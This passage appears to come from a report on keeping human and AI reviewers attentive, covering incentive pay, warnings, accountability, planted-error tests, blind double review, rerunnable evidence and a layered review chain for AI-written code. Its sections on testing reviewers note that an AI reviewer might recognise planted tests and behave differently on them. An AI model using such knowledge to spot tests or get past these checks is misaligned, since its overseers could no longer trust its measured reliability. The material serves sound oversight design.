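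### What the money rewards

A person can have good reason to accept an AI's answer even when they would do better themselves, because solving the problem takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person who cares only about their own payoff accepts the AI's answer when:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

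Suppose someone would be right 80% of the time if they worked out the answer themselves, but would give up 1p to avoid the effort. If the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to 6p, they will accept the AI's answer as long as it has at least a 63% chance of being right. If the reward and penalty add up to 60p, the AI needs a 78% chance. Higher stakes therefore bring the person's interests closer to the employer's, but don't fully align them while checking takes effort.

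A bonus for solving the problem independently can close the gap. It must equal the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which is 1.25p in this example. Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people who identified distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image themselves only when the AI was unsure of its answer. In every group, a person could earn at most £1.80.

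The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The bonus for every image led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy, because it also paid them to solve images that the AI was likely to solve better.

| What earned the money | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking in the top 10% for accuracy | Emissions figures | No clear change |
| Accurate ratings | Rating answers | No significant change |
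| Each right answer, with a loss for each wrong one | Film details | Slightly less reliance on the AI |
| Each right answer, with immediate feedback | Puzzles | Twice as many rejections of wrong advice |
| Solving any image correctly without the AI | Photographs | People pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy |
| Solving an image correctly without the AI when it was unsure | Photographs | Less over-reliance and better accuracy |

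The tasks differ too much for this table to rank the rewards. Still, a reward for correct decisions seems to work better when each decision counts and people learn how they did. An employer can pay for correct decisions only where it knows the right answer, for example because it has secretly planted an error.

Paying for evidence of checking avoids that problem, but reviewers may produce the evidence without checking carefully. Holstein and colleagues prevented this by requiring both an independent attempt and a right answer for the bonus. A company that paid reviewers for opening files or spending time on them would not have that safeguard. People can open everything and still miss faults, as they did in the circuit-board experiment.

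None of these experiments compared pay for output with pay for accuracy, though many workplaces judge reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue. The flat fee in the emissions experiment also rewarded speed, since a participant who finished in half the time earned twice as much per hour. A small bonus for accuracy may fail because it competes with the reward for finishing quickly.

### Warnings that an AI makes mistakes

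Warning reviewers about AI errors costs much less than paying them bonuses. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to play doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Participants judged whether each sample contained more dark or light cells. An AI's label appeared above each sample, and 10 of the 60 labels were wrong, all on the same kind of closely mixed sample.

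In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. A third group received no figure. These are the error rates on the samples that the AI labelled wrongly:

| Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
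| None | 29% | 19% |

The difference between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group was statistically clear only in the second half of the trials with the AI. By then the uninformed group was making more errors, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed about as careful as before. The experiment was too small to show whether "20% wrong" had a different effect from "80% correct", which conveys the same fact.

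At the end, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, so a belief that the AI was perfect does not explain their deference. The warning may have worked by making people look more carefully from the start rather than by correcting a false belief about the AI.

In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. But in a third experiment, warned people who worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

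The task was short and easy, and people could compare the AI's label with the sample directly below it. They also read the warning just before starting, so the experiments do not show whether it would still work after months of routine approvals. A warning may help less when an AI reviewer misses a fault and reports nothing, since Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors.

### Pilots who felt accountable

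Organisations often hope that people will check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this on pilots accustomed to computerised cockpits, who flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

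The second result may reflect differences between the pilots. A conscientious pilot may feel responsible and check the instruments without one causing the other. Experience could also lead to both, if it teaches pilots which instruments to check and makes them more aware of their responsibilities. Or pilots who noticed that they were checking carefully may then have described themselves as accountable. The link is also more likely to be a coincidence than one the researchers had predicted, because they found it in an analysis they ran after the main comparison.

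The finding that imposed accountability had no effect is also hard to interpret. Pilots already answer to their employers for their flying, and a mistake can kill them, so an experimenter may be able to add little to the accountability they already feel. In Cymek's experiment, the prospect of individual feedback restored checking among people who shared a task. Accountability may therefore help most where nobody could previously tell who had done the checking.

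The study also gives a reason not to rely on reviewers' accounts of their own checking. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had made their decisions, the pilots tended to remember expected signals that had not been there. A reviewer could likewise honestly report having seen a passing test that was not there.

### Telling unwilling reviewers from unable ones

Unwillingness explains only some missed faults. People change how often they object when objecting takes more typing, and they reject more bad advice when they receive money and feedback, so at least some of them could have done better before. But people who had the emissions rules on the screen still missed most violations, and more pay would not teach them how to apply the rules.

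The explanations based on attention and capacity both remain plausible, though the Wharton results suggest that time alone is not enough to restore checking. The institutional explanation also remains plausible, because organisations decide what they reward and whether approving is easier than objecting. The experiments on pay and warnings provide little evidence about social loafing, because participants did not share the work with another person.

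To separate the effects of pay and feedback, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to receive immediate feedback, payment for correct decisions, both, or neither. Every reviewer would get a realistic queue with few faults, an AI's verdict on each item, and the original evidence one click away. The software would record whether each reviewer opened the evidence.

Afterwards, reviewers would see the faulty items they had approved again, mixed with sound ones. This time they would have no AI verdict and no time limit, and would earn a generous payment for right answers. The results would point to different causes:

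| Cause of the miss | Opened the evidence the first time | Effect of pay alone | Finds the fault the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to check | Rarely | Large | Usually |
| Attention lapsed | Often | Small | Usually |
| Lacked the knowledge | Often | Small | Rarely |

If each reviewer's material contained one fault, researchers would need about 290 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of faults caught. They would need people who review for a living, because online workers may lack professionals' knowledge, and a short experiment cannot create the habits that professionals may have.

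## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind checks

Employers often find out late or never which items of ordinary work were faulty. A planted error solves this problem because it is a known fault, put in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each of 1,053 Claude Code sessions, and the testers reviewing the sessions stopped fewer than one in seven of the commands.

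Planted errors can measure the detection rate of human or AI reviewers at any tier. They may also keep reviewers attentive, but this is less certain.

### From an old bug to a planted one

Suppose the company in the login case wants to know whether its reviewers would catch a similar mistake now. A tester could proceed in five steps:

1. Choose a realistic fault, preferably a variation on one that got past reviewers before. Here, the tester writes a one-line change to a configuration file that would stop customers from paying. Another engineer confirms that it really is faulty.
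2. Hide it among real work. The change arrives from the usual agent account, with the usual kind of description and passing tests. The tester also submits some changes that are known to be sound, so that a reviewer cannot score well by rejecting everything.
3. Make sure it cannot cause harm. Before submitting the change, the tester adds it to a list that reviewers cannot see. The release system refuses to ship anything on that list, whoever approves it.
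4. Score each reviewer. The tester records the reason for a rejection as well as the verdict, because someone who rejects the change over its formatting has not found the fault.
5. Act on the score. If everyone misses faults in configuration files, the instructions or tools probably need to change. If the misses come on busy afternoons, the queue is too long. Retraining makes sense when one person misses faults that colleagues catch.

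The third step needs the most care, because a missed fault could cause a real outage if the block depended on a reviewer noticing it.

### False guns in real luggage

Airports run this kind of test every day. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. The system records the share of these images that each screener catches. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

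*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected images. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic a sample of 600 images looked. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a purse, where nobody would hide one. This was much more common when the computer had put the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

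Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real weapons the screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better on certification tests.

Undercover tests have produced far worse results. Good Morning America reports that in about 2015, inspectors from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints 95% of the time. The European scores come from different airports and a different test. An inspector with a hidden weapon tests the body scanner and the pat-down as well as the person watching the X-ray. A high projection score is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the checkpoint works, just as a code reviewer's good score is weak evidence that the rest of the release process works.

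Planted targets can also improve detection of real ones. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 displays, with feedback after each, helped students find a larger share of the ordinary Ts and did not increase false alarms. In a later experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and planted targets raised detection of the ordinary ones from 68.0% to 75.6%.

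The improvement did not extend to other kinds of faults. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most often and did not inspect more of each display, which may explain why. A code reviewer tested only with missing login checks may likewise get better at spotting those but not wrong currency conversions.

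Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted targets with a second reader in simulated breast screening. Either two people read each image and a third settled disagreements, or one person read it and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without.

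Each of the two experiments had only seven pairs of initial readers, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that planting a large number of faults may mainly make reviewers more willing to object.

### Ann, Bob and the till

Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to check. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) describes a contract that does this even when checking takes effort and only the monitor sees what the check reveals. A 2010 version of the paper uses a restaurant example to explain the idea.

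Ann, the owner, pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he can skip the count. If she pays more for one answer, he can give that answer without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

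The same reasoning gives a rule for reviewers. Suppose a tester plants faults in a share q of the items, and checking an item costs the reviewer effort worth c and always reveals the fault. The reviewer earns b for catching a planted fault and a for approving a sound item. Checking is better than approving everything unread if:

q × b > c

It is better than rejecting everything unread if:

(1 − q) × a > c

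If checking an item costs the reviewer $1 of effort and one item in ten contains a planted fault, the reviewer must earn more than $10 for catching a fault and more than $1.11 for approving a sound item for checking to be worthwhile. If only one item in 100 contains a planted fault, the reward for catching it must exceed $100. Rare tests therefore need large rewards or penalties, and Rahman acknowledges that employers may in practice be limited in what they can pay.

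An employer cannot avoid this cost by planting nothing. In Rahman's model, if the worker never did anything wrong, the monitor would have no reason to check, and the worker could then stop working. The employer has to arrange an occasional violation, and accept the cost, to keep the monitor checking.

An employer who uses Bob's contract for reviewers should apply its rewards only to items whose condition the tester already knows. Otherwise, reviewers could lose pay for reporting real faults, just as Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when Ann takes nothing, even if a waiter has stolen from the till. Rahman gives a similar example from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where the images that workers check include some whose quality is already known.

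The arrangement also fails if someone tells the reviewer which items are tests. The person who writes a planted fault should therefore not discuss it with the reviewer, and neither of them should decide when to plant one.

### What sixty planted faults can show

A perfect score on a few tests is weak evidence. The auditors' arithmetic for a clean sample of 60 also applies here. If a reviewer catches all 60 planted faults, we can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 5%. Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n tests with no misses is about 3 ÷ n.

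| Planted faults, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | Time needed at one test per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 weeks |

A miss rate estimated from only a few misses is imprecise. A reviewer who misses three of 60 planted errors has an estimated miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%.

A team of ten reviewers could collect 60 results in six days. That would be enough to judge the team's average catch rate, but not each member's. Someone who catches only 70% of faults would still get a perfect score on six tests about 12% of the time.

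An AI reviewer is much easier to test than a human one, because the tester can run thousands of planted faults through a copy of the system overnight. But the faults have to differ, because planting the same missing login check in 3,000 programs tests only how well the reviewer finds missing login checks.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

Planted faults can also help a team estimate how many real ones remain. Software engineers call this error seeding, and Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults, along with 30 real ones. If the real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about three-quarters of the real faults, so there are about 40 in total and about 10 remain. If the planted faults were easier to find, more than 10 remain.

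Two reviewers can also produce an estimate without any planted faults, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another, working independently, finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, and so probably about half of all the faults. If 15 is half, the total is 30:

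20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different faults, so about five remain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 36 even if the reviewers were independent.

Correlated errors make this estimate too low. If both reviewers tend to find the same easy faults, their lists overlap more, and a larger overlap produces a smaller estimate. Finds of 20 and 15 with 10 in common are what we would expect from 30 faults and independent reviewers, but also from any of the other combinations below:

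| Correlation between the reviewers | Faults in total | Faults nobody found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.41 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 75 |

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models, though on a different kind of task, so an estimate based on two AI reviewers is best treated as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. A reviewer who checks only logic and one who checks only permissions will find few of the same errors.

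A tester who plants faults knows how many there are and does not have to assume that reviewers find them independently of each other. If two reviewers find 20 and 15 of 40 planted faults, with 10 in common, the tester can count the 15 that both missed.

### Hiding the earlier verdict

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is a simple way to reduce one source of correlation. In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiment, people who could see that an earlier checker was almost always right checked less and less. Hiding the verdict removes that reason to check less, but it does not help with faults that both reviewers find hard to spot.

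It also takes more work, because the second reviewer has to start from the beginning and someone has to settle disagreements. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 items, 20 of them faulty. Each catches 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound items. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 100 items, nearly all of them sound. BreastScreen Victoria, the Australian service on which Chen and Howe modelled their experiment, takes on similar extra work. Two radiologists view each mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree.

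Reviewers also lose useful information when they cannot see what a colleague found. A team can avoid most of that loss by showing the second reviewer the first verdict only after they have recorded their own. The second reviewer can still change their mind, but the record keeps both their original and revised verdicts, so a manager can see how often people drop a correct objection after learning that someone else approved.

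### Evidence that someone else can rerun

Organizations can also require reviewers to leave evidence that a third party can test. For a code change, this might be a command that tries to log in and the result it returned. For a medicine, it might be the dose that the second nurse calculated from the original order. Such evidence is harder to produce without checking than a tick or a signature.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built an AI reviewer on this principle. One model lists what the finished work must do. It receives the task and basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot reduce the goal to passing the tests it was given. Other models design a check for each requirement, run it and judge whether the result is conclusive. Ordinary software then combines the results into a verdict, and a check that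 crashes or never finishes cannot count as a pass.

The researchers tested the system on computer tasks that an agent had attempted five times each. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it ranked a successful attempt first on 30. The same model did so on 24 when it only read the records and scored them. That comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because the system has few possible ranks and a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first was correct.

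Models still decide what the task requires and which checks would show that those requirements are met. If they overlook a requirement, the system can wrongly approve the work even with plenty of sound evidence. But another reviewer can see which requirements the system checked and notice the missing one, which is impossible with only a score.

### Explaining AI-written work to an auditor

Rerunnable evidence does not show whether the people responsible understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with comprehension audits, which resemble a doctoral oral exam. They designed the audits for leading AI research companies, where people increasingly approve code and experiments that AI agents produced.

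An auditor chooses a piece of work, studies it, and then questions the people responsible for it at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer for them. For each important part, at least one person must be able to explain the design, what the code does and why the team made its main choices. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts often don't know.

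If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The results do not affect anyone's performance review, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

A modest number of random audits can reveal widespread ignorance. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits, which would be expensive because each one needs an expert who knows the company's systems well.

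Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried these audits in practice. They also expect people to pay more attention if they might be audited. In the study they cite for this, by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable checked more, but holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. An engineer who understands the login change well enough to explain it might also still not notice that it locks customers out, so a company would need planted errors as well.

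### Three tiers and a thousand changes

A company could combine these safeguards in a review chain of one AI and two people. Before the AI sees a change, ordinary software runs the checks that have a definite answer, such as whether the program compiles.

| Tier | What it sees | What it must produce | How the company tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | The original request, the change and a working copy of the program, but not the agent's explanation | A list of files opened, checks that others can rerun, and a verdict of "pass", "fail" or "no verdict" | Thousands of planted faults in a copy of the system, and some in the live queue |
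| Human reviewer | The request, the change and the program, with the AI reviewer's report hidden until they record a verdict | The riskiest line in the change, and a short reason for approving or rejecting it | Planted faults of kinds that the AI reviewer misses |
| Release manager | Both reports, any disagreements, and a list of what nobody reviewed | A decision to release or hold, with a few of the checks rerun | Planted reports with a missing verdict, or with evidence that fails when rerun |

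In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a similar structure for AI agents. Each reviewer sees only the work and the requirement to check it against, and the agent cannot ignore a rejection. After too many rejections, the agent stops and reports which stage failed. In a pilot of 47 runs on five questions, eight of the nine corrections came from simple programmed checks. The pilot used a small model and no human reviewers, so it offers little evidence about a chain like the one in the table.

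Suppose 1,000 AI-written changes arrive each week, 20 of them faulty. The AI reviewer catches 16 and wrongly rejects 49 sound ones. It passes the other 935, of which four are faulty. The human reviewers have time for about 170 changes, which come from three places:

- The 100 riskiest changes that the AI reviewer passed. Suppose these include three of the four faults.
- A random 50 of the other changes it passed. These give the company an occasional look at work it considers safe.
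- A random 20 of the 65 changes it rejected. About five of these are faulty.

The queue includes rejected changes because hiding the AI reviewer's verdict would be pointless if every change had passed. Checking them also shows whether the AI reviewer's objections are sound. With three planted faults a week, about 11 of the 173 changes in the queue are faulty, or 6%. If people read only the 150 changes that the AI reviewer had passed, with no planted faults added, about 2% would be faulty, and people would be more likely to stop checking carefully.

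The choice of planted faults matters most for the human tier. Suppose people catch 80% of ordinary planted faults but only half of those that the AI reviewer misses. If the company tested them with ordinary faults, it would estimate that they let through 0.6 of the three real faults a week, when they actually let through 1.5. The company can find suitable faults by planting many different kinds in the AI reviewer's test system and keeping those the AI reviewer misses.

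In the login case, the AI reviewer would have given "no verdict" and the change would have gone straight to a person, who might still have missed the mistake.

With these figures, people read 150 of the 935 changes that the AI reviewer passed. The other 785 reach the release manager marked "not reviewed" and depend on the AI reviewer alone. The company has to decide whether it can accept that, using the methods for choosing what to leave unchecked.

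### When reviewers recognise the test

A planted error measures ordinary reviewing only if the reviewer does not recognise it as planted. Forensic laboratories have had this problem with announced tests, which arrive with different packaging and paperwork from real evidence. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research suggesting that analysts may behave differently during such tests, which could inflate their accuracy. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center slip mock cases into real work in six areas, from toxicology to fingerprints. The staff first studied how evidence normally reaches each section so that they could imitate it.

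Reviewers can know that tests exist, as airport screeners do, as long as they cannot tell which items are tests. Knowing that any item might be a test gives them a reason to check. An AI reviewer, too, might notice small signs that an item is artificial and check it more strictly than real work.

A company can test whether planted faults are recognizable by showing people, or another model, pairs of items, one with a planted fault and one with a real fault, and asking which fault was planted. Guessing would be right about 50 times in 100. If they are right 70 times, the planted faults differ from the real ones in some way they can detect. A score near 50 would not prove that the reviewer can't tell them apart, since the reviewer may notice something that the others missed.

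Planted faults may also differ from real ones in ways that nobody notices. Faults found after release can reveal this. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted faults, but customers report as many real faults that the reviewers missed as the reviewers caught. The reviewers then caught at most half of the real faults, so the planted ones were too easy or of the wrong kind. The tester can add the missed faults to the next round, but some kinds will always be missing because they have not yet happened and nobody has thought to plant them.

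### Testing the tester

A testing programme can itself become a formality. Grover (2016), in *Aviation Security*, told a Senate committee that the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, had found gaps in the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) use of threat image projection. The TSA had switched it off on some new X-ray machines for long periods because of software problems. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results, and the TSA had no regular process for checking whether every airport had sent them.

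The TSA also had local staff recruit people to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. It then hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and at most of them screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials already suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret. According to partial results, the gap narrowed after the TSA briefed airport directors and kept the contractor on.

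Local staff may have had reasons to want good scores, just as a software manager might prefer easy planted faults. An outside team should therefore run some of the tests and compare its results with the internal ones. The tester should also file a sealed list of planted faults before each round, so that nobody can later drop the ones reviewers missed.

Checking the outside team does not require an endless series of further teams, because anyone with the sealed list and the approval log can count how many planted faults got through without having to judge the work. In the same way, Ann can tell whether Bob was right because she knows what she took from the till. Judging whether the planted faults were realistic still takes an expert, and the best evidence for that is what later goes wrong.
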